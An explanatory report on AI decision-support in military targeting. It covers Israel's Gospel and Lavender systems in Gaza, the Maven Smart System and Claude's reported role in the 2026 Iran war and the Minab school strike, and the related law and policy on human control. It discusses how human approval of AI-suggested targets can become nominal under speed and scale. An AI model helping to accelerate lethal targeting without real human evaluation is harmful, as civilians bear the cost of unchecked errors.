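The accounts agree that people set the limits on civilian harm. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, Israel's high command issued an order letting mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They sometimes accepted a risk to five civilians, and rarely to ten or more. +972 Magazine's sources said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and that commanders had approved more than 100 civilian deaths to kill some senior militants.

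High command tightened the rules on 5 November. Officers then needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when they struck a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January 2024 they needed special permission for nearly all such deadly strikes.

The IDF acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said it had followed the law. It says it weighs military advantage against expected civilian harm separately for each strike. A ceiling of 20 still allows this, because an officer can reject a strike that falls below it. But an officer in a target operations room told +972 Magazine that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

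Any such limit also depends on a good estimate of who is in the building. Kingsley describes a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If phone use suggested that 75% of a sector's residents had left, they would assume that four people remained in a house that had 16 residents before the war.

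On 16 November 2023 Israel struck a house in a largely empty part of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The military said its target was a tunnel. Dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. The model used to estimate how many civilians were present could not detect people crowding together for shelter, and it missed many phones because of power and network failures. American special operations officers warned the Israelis about its accuracy that month. Because the military rarely counted the civilians it had killed, officers had little chance of discovering how inaccurate the estimates were.

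### Errors, limits and the number of strikes

Civilian deaths can rise because software misidentifies people, because commanders accept more deaths in each strike, or because faster target production allows more strikes. These causes multiply one another, as some invented figures show. Suppose that each mistaken strike kills one wrongly identified man in addition to the bystanders:

| Case | Strikes | Mistaken targets | Bystanders killed per strike | Civilian deaths |
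|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1 | 110 |
| Officers catch every mistake and cancel those strikes | 90 | 0 | 1 | 90 |
| Commanders accept more deaths | 100 | 10 | 5 | 510 |
| Ten times as many strikes | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 1,100 |
| More strikes and more deaths accepted | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 5,100 |
| The same, but with every mistake caught | 900 | 0 | 5 | 4,500 |

In the last two rows, perfect identification prevents 600 of the 5,100 deaths. Most of the victims are bystanders in strikes on correctly identified fighters. The reports from Gaza do not allow a real calculation of this kind, because no public record shows which strikes began with which software.

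The effect of speed is the hardest of the three to isolate. According to The Washington Post, Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts once added 50 targets in Gaza to the target bank each year and that the new machine produced 100 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. RUSI concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it.

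Commanders wanted a heavy bombardment before Lavender's output became available for automatic use. Of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days of the war, 1,329 were what the military called "power targets", a category that +972 Magazine describes as high-rises and public buildings. Software may have made the early pace of bombing possible, but commanders could still slow it. Israel's use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November 2023 to under 2,500 a month between February and May 2024, as it conserved ammunition and tightened its rules.

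The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". This could be true of an individual strike, if better information led officers to choose a safer time or a smaller bomb. But total harm could still rise if officers carried out many more strikes.

### Finding a man is not forecasting an organisation

Gospel and Lavender classify places and people, and "Where's Daddy?" shows where someone is. Striking a home requires forecasting only that the intended target will still be there when the bomb lands. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked his location. Kingsley reports that he had left and that the strike killed two women.

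None of these tools is reported to forecast whether Hamas would respond to the strikes by replacing its dead, changing how it communicated or recruiting from bereaved families. Identifying every fighter correctly would not have answered that question. B. himself predicted that the families' grief would make it easier for Hamas to recruit ten years later.

Two former senior commanders told The Washington Post that Unit 8200's focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise on 7 October. An experienced analyst had uncovered Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time, and the organisation failed to act on the plans. Former leaders said that the unit had weakened a culture in which junior analysts could take warnings directly to top commanders. They were speaking with hindsight, and a warning that came true is easier to remember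 than the false alarms around it. The episode does not show that people generally anticipated Hamas better than software could.

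## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which has a wider range of functions than Gospel or Lavender. The program, made by the software company Palantir, combines sensor reports, intelligence files and tools for planning strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours. On the same day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

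### From a detection to an order

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains what systems like Maven do with data. Suppose Blue is looking for Red's fuel tankers again. The system takes in drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports, weather and the positions of Blue's own units, and links related items. Object-recognition software marks shapes that look like tanker trucks. Blue's staff see the trucks on a shared display, along with the units that could hit them. Once someone has decided to strike, the system can write the order in the right format and send it.

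Much of the time Maven saves is in the steps between detecting a target and striking it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a video described by KTVZ that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Maven lets them drag a target through a single program and plan in minutes what once took hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon also relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

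Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command and ran the American campaign, wrote in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". People also do much of the work before that decision, such as recording what a building is used for, working out its coordinates and deciding whether an old file needs a new satellite image. The officer who approves a strike relies on this earlier work and may not be able to see how old it is.

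The role of language models is much less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. "Suggested" could mean that Claude sorted a list analysts had already compiled, or that it played a far larger role by proposing sites nobody had nominated. Lawmakers who oversee the military also seemed uncertain, judging by NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* recounts.

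### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps's first experiment with the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025 and that every American combatant command had licences by early 2026.

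The comparison measures how much work a given number of people can do, not how many targets either team identified correctly. It is also not a controlled experiment like DARPA's RAID trials. The Army's sensors and networks had nineteen years to improve between the two dates, so Maven may not account for the whole hundredfold saving.

As with target production in Gaza, more strikes can mean more mistakes even if accuracy stays the same. If the Army gave Maven to all 2,000 people and they handled 100 times as many targets as before, they would have to cut their error rate to a hundredth of what it was to keep the number of mistakes from rising.

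Critics often quote old accuracy figures for Maven. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and much less often in snow. Those figures come from earlier software and are weak evidence of how accurate the version used in Iran was. They also measure tank recognition, while the skill that mattered at Minab was recognising that a building's use had changed. A classroom block on a former naval base may look much as it did when sailors used it.

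### The pace of the strikes

In a sworn declaration quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Stanley said the US military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000 targets, or about 430 a day.

The time people spent on each target is not public. As a rough illustration, 20 people working 12-hour shifts have 240 working hours a day, which would allow about 14 minutes for each target if they had to review 1,000 that day. A staff of 2,000 could spend 24 working hours on each.

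The real figure for the first day was probably higher than 14 minutes, because staffs normally prepare fixed targets long before a war starts. The school was a fixed target, so nobody had to judge it in the few minutes that the Vincennes and Patriot crews had. The evidence that it was a school had been available for years.

### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Its building had once been inside the compound. According to satellite analysis by Amnesty International, cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the war, the school had its own website and was active on social media.

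#### Deaths and responsibility

Counts of the dead differ slightly. UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, and the local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media reported 168. The United States almost certainly carried out the strike. The Associated Press concluded in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that at least one American missile hit the school. Shalev reports that Cooper acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump had at first blamed Iran.

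#### Outdated intelligence

The best-supported explanation is that American officers used old information. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had called the strike a targeting mistake. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, including officials, but they agree with each other and with the satellite images.

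Later reports suggest that the military had several chances to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not exchange the necessary data, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN of repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their claim that senior officials ignored these warnings and that this contributed directly to the strike, which is a more serious charge than the missed note but has fewer sources.

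It is still unknown whether anyone reviewed recent images of the school before the strike. Semafor reports that new walls and a separate entrance were visible from space, and that military experts could not say whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new images. A human reviewer who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

#### The part played by AI

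More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. No official finding published so far answers that question. O'Connor mentions media reports that blame over-reliance on AI along with old intelligence and ignored warnings, while Semafor's sources say humans were at fault. No published document shows that Maven's object recognition misread the building or that Claude proposed it as a target.

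Semafor's sources may be right about where the error began, but that would not rule out a role for the software. If officers entered an old coordinate and Maven displayed it alongside a thousand recent ones, the program would not have created the error, but it would have helped pass it quickly to people who had many other targets to consider.

A human check catches such an error only if it draws on separate evidence. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 targets on a list are out of date. A reviewer who compares each site with new satellite images and catches 80% of the errors leaves four. Rereading the files that the errors came from would leave all 20, however many reviewers did it, even though they could truthfully say that a human had checked each target.

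Better software might have helped by flagging every target that nobody had confirmed for a year, or by comparing dated images and marking a new wall, but only if it had access to the right records. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to using such systems for ammunition supply and air planning was that individual units kept the data in their own slides and spreadsheets. The missed note at Minab seems to have been a similar problem with much worse consequences.

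Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". The Pentagon had also reduced the human effort devoted to protecting civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon adopted a strategy in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Nobody can say whether they would have saved this school, but the target file lacked a map of civilian sites near the naval base.

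### The inquiries

The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command received the findings in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the findings had been delayed since then because investigators needed to look further, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

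At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing appears to be the one announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a notice from Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The witnesses discussed the general risk of AI in targeting and did not establish what Maven had done at Minab.

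The next day, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the missile hit the building the Americans had aimed at. This ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door.

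The mission's statement that the United States targeted the building deliberately does not mean that American officers knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission and the leaked American findings therefore agree on much of what happened, including the probable use of outdated intelligence, but differ over how much blame it deserves.

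The mission had to infer from outside what went wrong in American planning, and Shalev writes that the US government answered none of the mission's three letters. The report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. As Gulf News reports them, neither response offered another explanation of how the school became a target.

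Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and civilian protection.

### What to do with the time saved

The military case for speed is strongest when the target moves. If a missile launcher needs 30 minutes to drive out of a tunnel, fire and hide again, a staff that takes an hour to approve a strike will always be too late. Approval in ten minutes leaves 20 minutes for the weapon to arrive, and may save the soldiers or civilians the missile was aimed at.

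Faster processing can also let staff use more of the information they have. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Some of that information might have shown that a target was a mistake. The note about Minab was this kind of information, but it did not reach the right people even though the military had Maven.

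Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, sees the opposite danger. He told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate. He also warned that a design flaw can do outsized damage when turning intelligence into recommendations depends so heavily on one system.

Both arguments can be correct because a commander can use the time that software saves in different ways. Take a staff with 100 working hours a day, and software that cuts the preparation of a strike from two hours to six minutes:

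| | Preparation per target | Checking per target | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 40 |
| Time saved goes to more strikes | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | About 167 |
| Time saved goes to checking | 6 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes | 40 |

In the second row, each target still gets as much scrutiny as before, so mistakes increase only because strikes do. Feldstein worries about a fourth possibility, in which commanders want even more strikes and cut the half-hour too. The public record shows a great many strikes in Iran but not how long the checks took, so it is not enough to determine which of these happened.

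Commanders do not need to decide on every target at the same speed. The launcher justifies a quick decision, but the school would have been in the same place a week later. A rule that no fixed site goes on the target list without a recent image would slow the first day's bombing somewhat but would not affect the pursuit of launchers. The delay would matter most in a surprise attack, when commanders want to hit command posts and air defences at once, but they could do most of the checking while they planned the war.

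Lewis told O'Connor that checking the answer afterwards matters most. A military that does not count its mistakes cannot tell whether its software makes them more or less common. The Israeli military had the same problem with its estimates of how many civilians were in a building.

### Did anyone foresee what Iran would do?

Strikes on the first day of the war killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and his son succeeded him. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. There is no public evidence that Maven or any other software forecast this response.

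Maven's known work in the war was to find, rank and process targets. Of the functions Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list, the nearest to prediction is a system that alerts a senior commander to unusual enemy behaviour and assesses the risks. They give this as an example of what such software can do and don't report how often it has been right.

Human forecasts are almost as hard to judge. Feldstein said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory and that they "have been surprised" when the war did not bear this out. If so, the leaders' expectations were poor, but their analysts may have given them better forecasts. Iran had threatened to close the strait many times before, and planners could have taken the threat seriously without software. Without the forecasts that staffs wrote before the war, outsiders cannot tell whether the staffs missed the danger or their superiors discounted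 it.

By July, according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. That shows how fast the military had worked through its list, but it is a poor measure of what Iran had left. If Red has 200 launchers and Blue knows where 160 are, Blue can destroy every launcher on its list and still face 40. Red will also learn from those losses how to hide the rest, so the methods that found the first 160 may stop working.

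The Pentagon could make the missing comparison between its staff and its software by scoring weekly forecasts from each, such as how many missiles Iran would fire and at which bases. By late November, this would have produced more than 30 rounds of forecasts about an enemy with good reason to change its habits.

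## The law of attack and the rules on human control

Whether the strike at Minab was lawful depends on what its planners expected and could have checked, and targeting software affects both. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core rules still bind them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as legally required.

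### How forecasts enter the legal test

Article 48 contains the duty of distinction, which permits attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. Red's fuel warehouse qualifies because Red's army uses it, and would stop qualifying if the army left and a grocer took it over.

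"Purpose" means intended future use, so Blue may sometimes rely on a forecast. An intercepted order to park tankers in a school on Friday is evidence of Red's purpose for that school. A software estimate of 70%, based on what Red has done with schools in other towns, is much weaker evidence. If doubt remains, Article 52 requires Blue to presume that the school is civilian, and Article 50 requires a similar presumption for people. Neither article gives a percentage, so officers who choose a cut-off score for software such as Lavender are making a legal decision as well as a technical one.

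Under the proportionality rule in Article 51, an attacker must weigh expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both are forecasts. Blue has to estimate how many civilians will be near the warehouse when the bomb lands and what Red will do without the fuel. If Red can switch to a second depot overnight, the strike gains little, and a number of civilian deaths that might otherwise have been proportionate may be excessive. Software that predicted Red's response well would improve both the legal assessment and the plan.

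Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must verify targets, limit civilian harm, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

Courts assess all this from the attacker's position before the strike. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating Finnmark, in northern Norway, though it convicted him of other crimes. He had ordered the destruction because he expected a strong Soviet pursuit, which did not come. The tribunal judged the facts as they appeared to him at the time. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, the commander of Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected after making reasonable use of the available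 information. Acting on a wrong forecast of the enemy can therefore be lawful, though it may not be if the forecast was careless.

### When the software and the commander disagree

Suppose Blue plans to bomb the warehouse at night, and a village hall stands beside it. The strike will kill one civilian, a night watchman, if the hall is empty, and 21 if families are sheltering there. Blue's software uses phone activity to estimate a 5% chance that families are in the hall, which gives an average of 2 deaths (1 + 0.05 × 20). But a patrol has just told the commander that buses full of people reached the town at dusk, so the commander puts the chance at 50%, which gives an average of 11 deaths.

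If delaying Red's attack would justify up to 5 expected deaths, the strike is proportionate on the software's forecast and disproportionate on the commander's. The law sets no such number, and the Protocol does not define "expected" as a statistical average.

Neither forecast uses all the evidence. The software has no data on the buses, and the commander may be giving a vivid report too much weight. Say that buses arrive at dusk on 80% of the nights when families use the hall and on 10% of other nights. Starting from the software's 5%, the patrol's report raises the probability to about 30%:

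0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

That gives about 7 expected deaths, which is still too many. A commander who approved the strike by citing the software's figure of 2 would be ignoring information they already had.

If the software had given 11 and the commander 2, the commander would need a reason that the software's data could not reflect, such as a patrol that had just walked through the hall and found it empty. A general feeling that the software was too cautious would be a poor defence, especially if its earlier forecasts had been accurate. Either way, the warehouse will still be there in an hour, so Blue should send a drone to look at the hall if it can.

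The bomb's actual effects cannot settle whether the attack was lawful. If the commander had good grounds to expect 2 deaths, 21 deaths would not by themselves make the attack unlawful. But it would be unlawful if the commander expected 11 deaths and went ahead, even if the hall turned out to be empty.

This test could be very lenient towards an army that relies in good faith on bad software, unless the choice of software must also be reasonable. If an army seldom checks its estimates against the number of people actually killed, as happened in Gaza, it has weak grounds for trusting the next estimate.

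### Does a human have to make the evaluation?

The ICRC reads "those who plan or decide" in Article 57 as meaning human beings, and argues that people have to make these evaluations themselves. Proportionality also has no common unit for military advantage and civilian harm. Weighing a week's delay at a river against a number of dead civilians requires deciding how much each matters, which takes judgement rather than prediction.

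Governments have partly accepted this. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has met in Geneva for years. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on which the experts had found provisional consensus, states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It also calls on states to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human".

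The opposing argument is that the law regulates the results of an attack and the care taken in it, but leaves armed forces free to decide who or what does the calculating. Commanders already rely on blast models they could not work through by hand. An officer who switches on the Phalanx gun does not evaluate each incoming missile separately, and few lawyers consider that unlawful. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly states that distinction and proportionality bind the people who use a weapon and do not require the weapon itself to make legal determinations.

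Both camps agree that a human bears the duty, but they disagree about how far in advance and how generally a human may carry it out. Suppose a commander orders strikes on any fuel tanker on the north road after dark. At dusk, the commander judges that destroying each tanker would justify an expected half a civilian death, because losing 12 tankers would delay Red's attack by a week. An autonomous weapon then searches the road all night. Once it has destroyed 12 tankers, destroying a thirteenth would bring almost no further advantage but pose the same risk to civilians, so the commander's judgement at dusk no longer holds.

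A cap of 12 engagements would solve this problem. The experts' draft lists such caps among its measures, along with limits on duration, area and types of target. A careful commander would set a cap whichever view of the law is correct.

The two readings differ in practice if the software can do the updating. It might count burning tankers, recalculate the remaining advantage and stop by itself. The ICRC's reading would still require a human to make that evaluation, while the Pentagon's would let the commander rely on the software if tests had shown that it stopped when it should.

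The wording of the Protocol does not clearly settle how much of the evaluation people must do themselves. Its drafters wrote in the 1970s with human attackers in mind, so "those who plan or decide" establishes only who bears the duty. The better argument for a human evaluation is practical, since wars produce facts that nobody thought to give the software, such as the buses at dusk.

A person can also satisfy a formal rule by approving an attack without evaluating it. The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds checking that a voice was male made a human decision without assessing proportionality.

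### Could an accurate tool become compulsory?

Article 57 requires "all feasible precautions" in the choice of means and methods of attack. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. If the staff already has a tool that can reveal a mistaken target in ten seconds, a commander who refuses to consult it will need a good reason.

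Precision-guided bombs are the closest comparison. States have not accepted a general duty to buy them or to use them in every attack. However, a commander who has one to spare but chooses an unguided bomb for a target in a crowded town may well break the rule. Similarly, an army would not have to acquire good software, but might have to use any it already has.

Requiring the software's approval as well as the officer's could reduce mistaken attacks even if the software were no more accurate than the officer. Suppose Blue's staff nominate 100 civilian buildings by mistake, and the officer and the software each approve 10 of them. If their errors are unrelated and Blue attacks only when both approve, it hits one building instead of 10. Blue also attacks fewer valid targets. If the officer and the software each recognise 90% of them, Blue attacks 81 in every 100 instead of 90. In practice,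 the officer and the software often work from the same files, so their errors will overlap and the benefit will be smaller.

A duty to consult the software in this way would not require anyone to follow its advice. It would be easier to justify for identifying targets than for predicting what an enemy will do. An army can test whether software detects a new wall in dated images, but nobody has published a test showing that software now in service predicts an adaptive adversary's actions better than a staff does.

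This protection has a gap, because precautions apply to each attack separately. Even if software lowers the rate of mistakes, an army that attacks much more often may still make more mistakes in total, and the law of attack does not limit the number of lawful strikes.

### Reviews before use, responsibility afterwards

Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. It is unsettled whether these reviews must cover decision-support systems, which damage nothing themselves but influence what an army attacks.

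Software also changes after a review. Under the experts' draft, states should review modifications that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The same principle would be useful for software that recommends targets, because a small adjustment, such as lowering the cut-off score, can add many wrong names without anyone rewriting the software.

Individuals and states can both be responsible for an unlawful strike. Under Articles 86 and 87, commanders must prevent and punish violations by their subordinates. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime if the commander had information pointing to it and failed to take feasible steps. This doctrine is hard to apply to software because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The commander is instead responsible for deciding to use the program and for how the crew uses it.

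A criminal conviction also depends on state of mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An officer who sincerely believes an absurdly low estimate of casualties lacks that knowledge. Lawyers disagree about when recklessness is enough for other war crimes, so the UN mission's view that the failure at Minab went beyond negligence matters more.

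State responsibility is broader than individual criminal responsibility. Under Article 91, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations, whether or not a court convicts anyone. Suppose one analyst files a warning in the wrong place, a second reuses an old coordinate, and an officer approves the strike without asking for a new image. Possibly none of them committed a crime, but the state may still have failed to take feasible precautions. This responsibility is hard to enforce because victims can seldom bring a powerful state before a court, and they need evidence that the state holds.

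The experts' draft contains the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". That principle is sound, but it does not establish which person should have caught an error. Records can help with that if they preserve what the software recommended, what data it used and what the officer saw.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that these weapons be designed to allow the people in charge "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

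Under the policy, the weapon must allow human judgement, but a human does not necessarily have to approve each target. A commander might exercise that judgement hours before a strike, when deciding where and when to activate the weapon. The policy also does not ban any category of autonomous weapon outright. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition.

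Flexibility has some merit, because a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a drone searching a town can often wait. But two officials can disagree completely about what is appropriate and both claim to follow the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about such weapons.

The testing requirements are more exact. Tests must give confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Go program KataGo shows why this matters, since it would have passed any test against ordinary players but failed one against opponents who had studied it. The weapon must also end an engagement or request more operator input if it cannot complete it within the intended time and area.

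Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. Exemptions from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and operator-supervised weapons that strike equipment rather than people to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

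#### The gap for decision-support systems

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to exclude software that only recommends targets. Suppose the same image classifier runs on an armed drone and on an analyst's computer. Three senior officials have to review the drone if it fires on what the classifier identifies. The directive requires no such review when the computer shows the result to an officer who then orders an air strike, even if the officer approves 300 targets a day.

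One argument for this distinction is that the officer is the safeguard. The law of war and the Pentagon's general principles on AI also still apply. Extending the directive to every program that influences an attack would cover weather forecasts and spreadsheets. But a much narrower rule could cover only software that nominates specific people or buildings, and require tests of how many mistakes the officer and the software make together under a wartime workload.

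#### The 2026 revision

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

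The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also orders faster adoption and rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the subject. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accuses the administration of giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). How much the change affects targeting depends largely on the new directive.

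Congress may settle some of this. Liang reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the phrase in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

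The Senate version would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That could supply the kind of evidence missing from the Patriot record, where nobody published a count of the errors that crews caught. But the administration had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee testing. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, so it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would be adopted.

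### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Senate's interest followed a dispute over whether a company may limit how the military uses its AI. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

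As Liang describes them, neither safeguard covered target recommendations that a human approves. According to press accounts, Anthropic's Claude made such recommendations in the war with Iran, so the dispute was not about whether AI could help find targets.

The government's case is that an elected government and its chain of command, unlike a supplier, answer for how a country fights, and that a commander cannot depend on a tool that its maker might withdraw in the middle of a battle. The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a military AI system, or materially modify one without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

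On the other side, a company may know better than its customer where its model fails, and suppliers in other industries can refuse to sell a product for a purpose they consider unsafe. "Any lawful use" is also a permissive standard when the law is unsettled. No treaty bans fully autonomous weapons as such, and the defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09. A company that accepts the phrase agrees in advance to any future policy that stays within the law.

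The worry about reliability is easier to resolve than the one about authority. A contract could fix the permitted uses before delivery and forbid the company to change or disable the model afterwards, so commanders would know in advance what they could rely on. But such a contract would not satisfy an administration that objects to any private limit on lawful military action, or a company that objects to a particular use on any terms. Legislation would give limits a stronger democratic basis than a vendor's terms or a secretary's memo, and would apply equally to a competitor willing to sell without conditions.

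### British plans

The British government wants faster targeting and has also promised to keep people involved. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. In 2025 it announced more than £1 billion of spending, including on a "Digital Targeting Web", due in 2027, that would connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. For example, a ship or satellite might detect a target and a jet or drone might then attack it.

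"Involvement" is a looser word than "control", because in a network of this kind it could cover choosing the search area, confirming the target, picking the weapon or only watching. The policy will have little effect on a particular strike until commanders specify which of these decisions a human must make and how much time that person has to make them.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

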